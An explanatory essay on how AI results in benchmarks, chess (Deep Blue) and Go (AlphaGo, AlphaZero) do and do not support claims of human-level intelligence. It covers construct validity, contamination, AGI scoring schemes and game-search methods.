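# What AI results in board games, eighth-grade science exams and pronoun puzzles show about human-level intelligence

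## How a test score becomes a claim about intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. Researchers usually measure their progress by giving a machine a task that people do and comparing the results. Much of the argument over whether machines are getting close to human intelligence has relied on board games, school science exams and puzzles about pronouns.

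In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. The rules take a few minutes to learn, and the best players start training as children. A science exam for thirteen-year-olds has multiple-choice questions such as "Which of these conducts electricity best: a rubber band, a glass rod, a copper wire or a wooden spoon?" In a pronoun puzzle, the reader has to decide what "it" refers to in a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large." Almost any adult answers "the trophy" without noticing the ambiguity. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase, though the grammar stays the same. Readers seem to get the answer from knowing how objects and containers behave.

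People care about these tests because a right answer appears to imply something about what else the machine could do. They don't need the answer itself, such as what is too large for a suitcase.

### From doing X to being able to do Y

Let X be the tested task and Y something wider, such as reasoning about everyday situations or picking up a new job. The argument goes like this:

- People who can do X can usually also do Y.
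- This machine can do X.
- So this machine can probably do Y.

There is decent evidence that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in pupils' performance across school subjects, and psychologists have kept finding it in mental tests ever since. Someone with a better vocabulary than most will, on average, also be better than most at mental arithmetic and pattern puzzles. Psychologists summarise these correlations in a statistical quantity called the g factor, which typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on any given cognitive test. At least half of the differences remain unexplained, so even among people, being good at one task makes being good at another likely but not certain. The cause of the correlations is still largely unknown.

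Whatever explains the link between test scores and other abilities, the evidence for it comes from people, who have similar brains and grew up among physical objects and other people. A child who picks the copper wire on a science exam has probably handled wires and spoons, can read, and could ask what "conducts" means. Success on the test accompanies other abilities because much of the same brain and experience produces both.

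A machine can do a task by different means than a person would. A pocket calculator does long division faster than any person. In a person, that speed would be some evidence of being good with numbers generally, and perhaps of being clever. We don't conclude this about the calculator because we know roughly how it works. Similarly, a Go program that picks its moves by calculating ahead on a board may have no way to read a sentence, let alone solve a pronoun puzzle. Inferring broader ability from a machine's score assumes that anything that does the task has that ability, but the evidence comes only from people.

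The conclusion may still be true, because a machine might do X by a method that also gives it Y. To find out, someone has to examine the method or test Y directly.

The case is less clear-cut for language models, which are neural networks (programs with many adjustable numbers that are set by training) that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next or missing words. A language model can at least attempt any task that can be put into words, so one can ask whether models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, as people do. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 sets of test tasks, 17 of them meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning or knowledge. The models' ranking on a reasoning test often matched their ranking on tests of other capabilities as closely as it did their ranking on other reasoning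 tests. Desai and colleagues conclude that tests with different labels may not be measuring distinguishable things, which is a more cautious claim than that machines have a g factor.

The argument fails even on the generous reading. A correlation of this kind means that models that beat their rivals on one test tend to beat them on another. It doesn't show that a model that equals people on one test also equals them on the other, which the step from X to Y requires.

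### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems with one another or with people. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon (what the researchers want to know about), a task and a metric. Its example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric counts an answer as right if it exactly matches the answer key.

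The word problems in GSM8K are a proxy, a task that researchers measure in place of a broader ability they cannot measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, so it depends on the claim as much as on the test. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but are less comfortable when people extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

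Contamination is one of several things that can raise a test score without any gain in ability. It occurs when test items, or close copies of them, are in a system's training data. Language models learn from so much text that this can happen by accident. Bean and colleagues point out that scores drop significantly on newly written questions like those in GSM8K, probably because contamination had helped with the old ones. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) suggest rephrasing the questions, or asking similar but distinct ones, to see whether the score drops.

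A shortcut is a cue in the test items that lets a program answer correctly without the ability being tested. Suppose people who write a science exam tend to make the correct option the longest, because they want it to be strictly true. A program that knows no science will then do better than guesswork by always picking the longest option. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of one task, makes shortcuts more of a worry. The model may learn the task or the habits of whoever wrote the examples, and its score on more questions by the same writers will look the same either way.

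Exams for people have a further weakness when a machine takes them, because examiners leave out whatever they can take for granted in people. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and whose problem-setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Language models have trouble with arithmetic on larger numbers, so a good result on AIME would not predict how well they handle it. Leaving out harder arithmetic matters very little for human contestants. Similarly, an examiner doesn't check whether a thirteen-year-old knows that spoons are solid.

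### Reading the number

A program that picks at random among four options will get about 25% of the questions right, and among two candidates for a pronoun about 50%. This is the chance baseline, the score that random guessing would get. To compare results across tests with different numbers of options, it helps to rescale them:

(score − chance) / (100 − chance)

The formula assumes, for simplicity, that a system knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Its expected score is then 100*k* + chance × (1 − *k*), and solving for *k* gives the expression above. A score of 60% becomes 35/75, or about 0.47, on four-option questions, but only 10/50, or 0.20, on two-option questions. The difference is smaller at high scores. A score of 90% becomes 0.87 with four options and 0.80 with two.

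The picture is crude. A system that can always rule out two of the four options, and never more than two, will score 50% and get a corrected score of 0.33, although it is never sure of any answer. The formula also corrects only for blind guessing, so a program that exploits a shortcut keeps all the points it gained that way.

The other reference point is the human baseline, the score that a stated group of people gets on the same items. That group might be adults who read English for the trophy sentence, a class of eighth-graders for the science exam, and the world champion for Go, so the meaning of "better than humans" depends heavily on which group is used.

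A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that noise alone could produce, given the number of questions. They classed 29 of the benchmarks as highly saturated because the leading models' scores were so close. Their index can also be high when all the leading models are stuck at a mediocre score, so these 29 benchmarks aren't necessarily solved. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is different from human-level performance, because models can all be above the human baseline and still differ measurably from one another. If a benchmark is valid, saturation may simply mean that the models have mastered the task.

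Games have no percentage of right answers, so players are given Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from game results. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Under the usual formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points, with a draw counting as half, so a 200-point lead predicts a score of about 76%. Adding 500 to everybody's rating would change none of these predictions, so a rating from a pool of programs that play only each other cannot be compared with a human grandmaster's rating.

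### How often anyone justifies the link

All this would matter less if benchmark builders routinely showed that their tasks measure the ability named in the title. In a study by Bean and colleagues, 29 expert reviewers checked whether they do by examining 445 articles from leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an existing one.

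Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, even though it was enough for authors to suggest that their design better captured what users want. Of all the articles, 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline, and just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

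These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the articles, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it doesn't cover chess or Go. Still, "about half" seems a safe summary, and that is low for a field that relies so heavily on test scores.

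### Two meanings of "human-level"

A machine can be human-level in the sense that it matches some group of people on one task. A calculator qualifies. The phrase can also mean matching people across a broad battery of tasks, which comes much closer to what most people have in mind when they talk about human-level intelligence. (Some researchers would object to both, because they think intelligence is about how quickly a system learns new tasks and not how many it can already do.)

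Hendrycks and colleagues have made the most specific attempt at the broad version. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

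| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Stronger models have come out since, so the totals only describe models from 2025. The differences among GPT-5's scores are more interesting than its total. It got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, such as recalling today what a user explained yesterday. In a person, that combination would indicate a neurological disorder. So the inference from X to Y fails even for a system that can attempt nearly any task in words.

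Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how one strength, taking in a very long text at once, can hide a gap in a model's memory. The model can use whatever is in that text as if it remembered it. This looks like memory on a short job, but they argue that it breaks down on work that builds up over days or weeks.

The total score is the weakest part of the scheme. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage still gets nine points for speed, and he doubts that a system unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They note that a system could score 90 points with no long-term memory storage and still be badly impaired, and they recommend reporting the full profile along with the total.

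In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a team at Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring ten faculties separately, with no overall sum. The team chose its own list, which includes attention, metacognition (knowing about and steering one's own thinking) and social cognition. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. "Human-level" could then mean stronger or weaker claims. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches nearly everybody. So far this is a plan illustrated with hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests are scarce for several of the faculties, including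 learning and attention.

A broad battery makes the inference safer because it directly tests many abilities that we would have to guess at from a single task, but it does not remove the inference. The ten abilities in the table come from correlations among people, and so does the evidence that a given item measures, say, working memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says of the whole approach that it is an open question whether an adapted item measures the same property in a machine as in a person, and that validation on human test-takers cannot answer it.

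## Deep Blue and chess as a test of intelligence

Deep Blue was an IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. In the forty years before that, several well-known AI researchers had expected that a machine would need something like human thought to play at that level, and so they treated chess as a test of thinking in general.

### Why chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, published *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (reprinted in 1988). They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". This was a reasonable view. The possible continuations in a chess game multiply so fast that nobody can check them all, so good players look at only a few promising ones. A machine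 would presumably need the same ability to pick them out.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a more specific prediction in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter thought that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that these programs would have general intelligence and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry instead.

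A third, more modest reason for studying chess was that it was convenient to experiment on. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* (fruit fly) of artificial intelligence in the mid-1960s. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, recalls in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989) that Kronrod may have been defending himself against physicists who complained that he was using up their computer time on a chess match. McCarthy explains the comparison by imagining someone telling an early geneticist to work on elephants because they are more useful than flies. The geneticist could reply that flies breed a new generation in two weeks, cost little to feed and fit into a bottle by the thousand. Ensmenger, in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, similarly writes that chess appealed to researchers because it was familiar and fairly simple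 but could still yield knowledge about more complex systems.

Kronrod compared chess in AI research to the fruit fly in genetics. He valued chess programs for what researchers learn while building them, and didn't think beating the champion would mean a program was close to general intelligence. Hofstadter thought that beating the champion would itself show that the program was generally intelligent.

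### How Deep Blue chose a move

Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built Deep Blue, described it in their 2002 paper *Deep Blue*. The machine's basic method was to generate sequences of legal moves and score the positions at the end of them.

The number comes from an evaluation function, a formula that estimates which side is better off. Newell and colleagues describe an early program that added up two measures, material (the pieces each side has) and mobility (the moves available to it). Suppose a pawn has a weight of 1 and each available move has a weight of 0.1. If White is a pawn ahead but has 28 moves to Black's 33, the position scores 1 + 0.1 × (28 − 33) = 0.5, a slight advantage for White. Deep Blue's function summed about 8,000 features in the same way, such as whether a rook stood on an open file. Its builders set most of the weights by hand, with advice from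 grandmasters.

To choose a move, the program assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. In the example below, White is to move and has three possible moves, each with three possible replies. The numbers are evaluations from White's side.

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a quiet move | +0.8 | +0.3 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
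| B: take a rook | +5.0 | −4.0 | +2.0 | −4.0 |
| C: push a pawn | +0.1 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Move B wins a rook (5 points), but one of the replies takes White's queen (9 points). The program scores each move by the reply that is worst for White, so it plays A. Averaging the replies would have favoured B, which shows why the program has to assume a competent opponent. In a deeper search, this method, called minimax, works from the bottom of the tree upwards, taking the lowest value wherever Black moves and the highest wherever White moves.

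The program can skip some of this work. Once it has scored A at +0.3 and found the −4.0 under B, it can skip the third reply to B, because B can't be worth more than −4.0. The first reply to C limits C to +0.1, so the program can skip the other two as well. It scores six of the nine positions and reaches the same decision. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, saves the most work when the program looks at the strongest moves first.

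Alpha-beta pruning saves an enormous amount of work in a deep search. If every position has 40 legal moves, a complete search to a depth of *d* plies (a ply is one move by one side) ends in 40^*d* positions. With perfect move ordering and an even *d*, a pruned search has to score only 2 × 40^(*d*/2) − 1 of them. At 200 million positions a second, a complete 12-ply search would take over 2,600 years, while a pruned search with perfect move ordering would take about 41 seconds.

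Deep Blue examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second, depending on the position. It had 30 processors and 480 special chips that generated and evaluated moves. In a typical middlegame position, it could search about 12 plies (six moves by each side) in the roughly three minutes it had for a move. It followed some lines much further, such as those where one side had only one good reply, because stopping in the middle of an exchange of pieces gives a misleading score.

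Deep Blue could sometimes choose a move without searching. Grandmasters had prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and the machine also had statistics from 700,000 master games. For endgames, it had databases with the correct result of every position with five or fewer pieces, and of some with six.

### The matches, and how people took them

Kasparov played an earlier version of Deep Blue in February 1996, losing the first game but winning the match. He won the first game of the 1997 rematch. Chabris recounts in *Brave New Chess World* that Deep Blue then won the second game in a style that shocked Kasparov and even the machine's developers. After three draws, Deep Blue won the sixth game and took the match 3.5 to 2.5. It was the first match Kasparov had ever lost, although his title was not at stake.

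Deep Blue scored 58% over only six games, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points under the Elo formula, and a draw in the last game would have tied the match. This is good evidence that Deep Blue was in the champion's class but weak evidence that it was the better player. IBM retired the machine without another match, but other programs soon surpassed the best human players. Kasparov has written that the period in which people could compete with machines ended for good soon afterwards, and that a chess app on a phone can now be stronger than Deep Blue.

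Experts' predictions of when a computer would become chess champion had been both too early and too late. Simon predicted in 1957 that it would happen within ten years, which was thirty years too early. After the 1996 match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students that computers were still many years from challenging the best human players. Deep Blue won the rematch fifteen months later, and McDermott (1997) admits in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that he was wrong.

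Some expectations about how a machine would match people at chess were also wrong. After the 1996 match, the New York Times asked several scientists what they now thought, in an article that also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Simon said he had not understood that machines would draw level with people through brute-force calculation. He still called what Deep Blue did thinking, because it combined calculation with selectivity, discarding useless possibilities as it went.

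That resemblance is weaker than it sounds, because a strong player drops a move that looks hopeless and is occasionally wrong, whereas alpha-beta pruning drops a move only when it provably cannot affect the choice. Some programs do drop moves on a guess, as people do, which is called forward pruning. According to McCarthy's *AI as Sport* (1997), chess programmers largely gave it up around 1969 because their programs kept throwing away good moves. McCarthy adds that Deep Blue reportedly did some forward pruning deep in the tree, so Simon's comparison has some basis.

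Hofstadter told the Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping wings. McDermott used the same comparison to argue that the machine did think, since an aeroplane really does fly even though it doesn't flap its wings. They agreed about what the machine did but disagreed about whether "thinking" is a name for the result or for the way people get there, and no chess match could settle that.

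The philosopher John Searle thought the whole discussion was crazy. He said that chess has perfect information and an optimal move in every position, so a machine that plays it better than people matters no more than a pocket calculator that adds better. He also held that human intelligence requires consciousness, which is a separate argument and would apply just as well to a machine that could do everything people can except be conscious.

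Davis, a computer scientist writing between the two matches, asked what else Deep Blue could do. It could not define checkmate or answer whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. A person who plays well enough to beat Kasparov can easily do both. The program implicitly contained the answer about the bishop, since it would never generate such a move, but it could use the rule only to generate moves. Davis also says that Deep Blue knew astonishingly little about chess, which seems harsh given that it eventually had thousands of hand-made features.

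Anyone could check that Hofstadter's prediction had failed, because the program that beat the champion could only play chess. General-purpose language models can discuss poetry as well as play chess, but specialised engines still outplay them.

### What the chess programmers left out

If chess was to be AI's fruit fly, its value would lie in the methods it produced, and McCarthy was disappointed in those. In *AI as Sport* he compares computer chess to what genetics would have become if researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

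McCarthy lists methods that human players use and tournament programs lacked. Besides forward pruning, people reason by analogy. If a move was bad in one position, they assume it is bad in a similar one unless something relevant has changed, whereas programs rejected the same move millions of times. People also split a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and then think about how the parts interact. McCarthy imagines chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares. He thinks people would play it almost as well as the ordinary game, while a program like those of 1997 could no longer search deeply.

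McCarthy's earlier talk has a real example, an endgame position that Hans Berliner, a chess master and computer scientist, published in 1974. Berliner used it to show that programs needed a global strategy, because one that looked five plies ahead would play the wrong move. McCarthy gave the problem to several programs at the 1989 computer championship. All of them solved it by brute force in three to twenty seconds, using tables of positions they had already searched. A person solves it by planning to walk the king around the pawns and capture one, while the enemy king has to stay close enough to stop another pawn from promoting. McCarthy points out that a longer walk would be no harder for the person but would require a deeper search by a machine that works through the moves one by one.

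Berliner correctly described how people solve the problem, but a machine did not need to solve it the same way. A search that goes deep enough will produce moves that look like the result of a plan, which may also be why watchers sensed something more than search in Deep Blue. Kasparov's adviser Frederick Friedel told the Times in 1996 that "mere tactics are translating into strategy".

### Moravec's paradox

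The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. Deep Blue is an example, because one of its builders had to sit across from Kasparov, type in his moves and move the machine's pieces, which a small child could learn to do.

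Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make seeing and moving efficient, and we do both without noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels like hard work. We therefore overestimate how hard chess is and underestimate how hard it is to pick up a pawn.

A simpler explanation covers much of the same ground. Programmers in 1997 mostly had to write down how to do a task. They could write down the rules of chess and a grandmaster's advice, but nobody could write down how to recognise a cup. The two explanations come apart over reading a newspaper article. Reading is a few thousand years old, so on the evolutionary account it looks as though it should have been easy to automate. It was very hard, as one would expect if the trouble was that nobody could state the rules. (Moravec could answer that understanding the article draws on older abilities,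 so this isn't decisive.)

The paradox is now much weaker for perception. Neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to state the rules, and by 2015 they could label photographs in a standard test about as accurately as a trained person. The paradox has held up better for movement. Robots can walk over rough ground and cars can drive themselves in some cities, but in the mid-2020s ordinary chores in an unfamiliar home were still difficult for robots. Software abilities are also still uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 much higher on mathematics than on visual processing.

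The evidence for Moravec's paradox as a general law was always weak, since it consists of a few striking examples. Nobody drew a fair sample of human tasks and checked whether the ones people find hard are easier for machines. The chess case supports the more modest claim that how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it will be to automate.

### What chess did measure

Chess still tests abilities that are useful outside the game. To beat a world champion, a program must search a very large set of possibilities efficiently and judge unfinished positions well. Route planners search a network of roads and use an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which roads to try first. Programs that check the design of computer chips search through combinations of values and discard whole groups of them once they find a contradiction. These methods don't descend from Deep Blue,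 but they deal with the same problem of having too many possibilities to try.

Researchers also learned from chess when they used it as Kronrod had hoped. *AI as Sport* gives the example of Barbara Liskov, who turned the endgame instructions in chess books into a program. Without needing a champion or a supercomputer, she found that the books contain a way to tell whether one position is an improvement on another, not really a procedure for winning. The player still has to find moves that lead to an improvement. McCarthy considered such comparisons an important part of human intelligence.

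Deep Blue's search would work for any two-player game with known rules and full information, but its evaluation function used thousands of features and weights that people had put in specifically for chess. Another game would have required a new evaluation function, built with a new set of experts. Nobody managed to write one for Go that was good enough to challenge the best players. The programs that eventually beat those players learned their evaluation functions, partly by playing against themselves.

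## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: a general method that yields game-specific skill

AlphaGo is a Go program built by DeepMind, a London AI company that Google owns. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned Go without seeing any human games, and a further version, AlphaZero, used nearly the same procedure to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. Most of these programs' knowledge of their games came from practice, so they are much harder than Deep Blue to dismiss as machines that people had filled with knowledge about one game.

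### Why Go resisted Deep Blue's method

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that a typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 80 plies, compared with about 250 moves and 150 plies in Go. That makes roughly 10^123 possible move sequences in chess and 10^360 in Go. Both are too many to search exhaustively, so the comparison is less informative than it seems.

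A better comparison is how many plies ahead Deep Blue could have searched. At 200 million positions a second and with perfect move ordering, a complete 12-ply chess search took about 41 seconds under the earlier assumptions. With 250 moves per position, the same search would take about 28 days, but an 8-ply search would still finish in 39 seconds. Losing four plies would weaken a chess program, but one that looks 8 plies ahead can still play a decent game.

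The bigger problem was the evaluation function. In chess, counting the pieces gives a usable estimate of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and a stone's worth depends on whether its group will survive, which may not become clear for dozens of moves. Searching 8 plies ahead helps little if the program can't tell whether the resulting positions are good.

A partial solution, Monte Carlo tree search, appeared in 2006. Early versions judged a position by finishing the game from there many times with quick, partly random moves and counting how often each side won. They mostly explored moves that had done well so far. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls that this shocked researchers like him who had grown up with minimax, where a program must check every move because a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. The new method deliberately skipped moves, and it worked much better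 in Go. Programs that used it reached the level of strong amateurs and stayed there for years.

### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two kinds of neural network. A policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, which guides the search toward the more probable moves. A value network estimates who will win from a position, as an evaluation function does.

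DeepMind's team first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an internet Go server, adjusting it to predict the human player's move. On new positions it predicted the move correctly 57% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. The team then used self-play, in which a copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game they adjusted it to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions and needs no worked examples. The resulting network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 continuations per move.

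The value network was harder to train. When the team used complete human games, the network memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could match a position to a game from training and output that game's result. The mean squared difference between its predictions and the results was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then used 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the errors were 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. A test on its training positions would have made the memorising network look much more accurate than it was, which is the problem that contamination causes in benchmarks.

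During a game, AlphaGo judged positions by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout, which worked better than using either alone. The search did better with the policy network that imitated people than with the stronger one from self-play. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the other network to settle on a single best one.

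In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Herbert Simon's remark that Deep Blue discarded useless possibilities fits AlphaGo much better, because AlphaGo neglected moves that looked unpromising, though it could be wrong about them.

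### The match against Lee Sedol

Lee had won 18 international titles. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul, losing only the fourth game. That score alone is weak evidence that AlphaGo was stronger, since a player of equal strength would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. A later version, AlphaGo Master, removed most of the doubt in January 2017 by winning all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

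People remember the match mainly for AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. In his tenth-anniversary essay, *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, writes that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. In an interview partly reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, explains that Go players learn to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and the stone later helped to win the game. Silver calls this creativity because the idea was new to people and they have since adopted it.

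The move was new and good. AlphaGo's policy network had learned from human moves and gave this one a low probability, which the search and the value estimates must have outweighed. Whether that counts as creativity seems to me to be the same kind of dispute as whether machines "think" or aeroplanes fly. The move shows that AlphaGo could find new ideas in Go, but it had no way of finding them in anything else.

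### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which has a single network that gives both move probabilities and a value. AlphaGo Zero uses no human games or quick playouts.

Its search consists of many simulations. Each starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. At every step, the program picks the move *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

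Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The symbols mean the following:

- Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).
- P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave the move before any search.
- N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have already tried the move, and Σ N(s, b) is the total over all the moves *b* available in the position.
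- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

The term after the plus sign is a bonus for exploration. It is large for a move that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries that move more often.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has made 100 visits and c is 1. The square root of the visit count is then 10.

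| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.170 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.06 | 0.115 | 0.175 |
| C | 0.20 | 5 | −0.25 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

Move A has the best average, but the next simulation follows B, because B's average is nearly as high and the search has tried it less often. If that simulation ends in a position that the network scores at −0.20, the average for B falls from 0.06 to (25 × 0.06 − 0.20) / 26 = 0.05. Its bonus falls too, so its total is now about 0.162. Move A again has the higher total, at 0.171, so the following simulation goes there. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits, which in a match is usually also the one with the best average.

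In the chess example with three replies, averaging them equally would have led White to take a rook and lose the queen. AlphaGo Zero reduces this danger by also choosing the opponent's replies by the formula, from the opponent's point of view. Once the search finds the reply that wins the queen, nearly all the visits go there. If that reply, worth −4.0, gets 98 visits out of 100 and the other two get one each, the average is −3.85, close to the minimax value. Averaging also helps when a neural network misjudges a position badly, as sometimes happens, because it dilutes a single error that minimax can carry all the way up the tree.

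### Learning from self-play alone

AlphaGo Zero started with random settings and played random moves. It improved because a search usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own. For each position in its practice games, the program stored the search's visit counts, turned into probabilities π, and the eventual result z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). Training then adjusted the network's own move probabilities p and value v to reduce

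(z − v)² − Σ π log p

along with a small penalty on large settings. The first part is smallest when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second when its move probabilities match those of the search. So the network learns to guess at once what the search had to work out, and the next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves still. No person has to say what a good position looks like.

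After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human players' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day.

AlphaZero applied the procedure to chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports its matches against Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and AlphaGo Zero in Go. Stockfish and Elmo had recently won the computer championships in their games.

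| Program and game | Practice games | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero (larger network), Go | 29 million | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
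| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60–40 |

The hours in the table understate how much computation AlphaZero used. Its practice games ran on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips at once, so the nine hours of chess would have taken about five years on a single chip.

Chess programmers also complained that the match was unfair to Stockfish, which had little memory for storing positions and had to spend exactly a minute on each move. I think this was a fair criticism of the exact margin. But DeepMind later ran a match of 1,000 games under tournament conditions, and AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. In the original match of 100 games, AlphaZero searched only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

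### How much practice that is

A professional who played ten games of Go every day for fifty years, which is more than anyone manages, would play about 182,500 games. In training, AlphaGo Zero played about 27 times as many in three days. AlphaZero played about 115 times as many games of Go and about 240 times as many games of chess.

AlphaGo Zero played many more games than a professional does, partly because people can learn so much about Go without playing. A student can take in much of the game's tradition from teachers and books in several years, but AlphaGo Zero had no means of learning from either. It had to rediscover knowledge that, as Silver and colleagues point out, the Go world collected from millions of games over thousands of years. Compared with that whole tradition, a few million games don't seem excessive.

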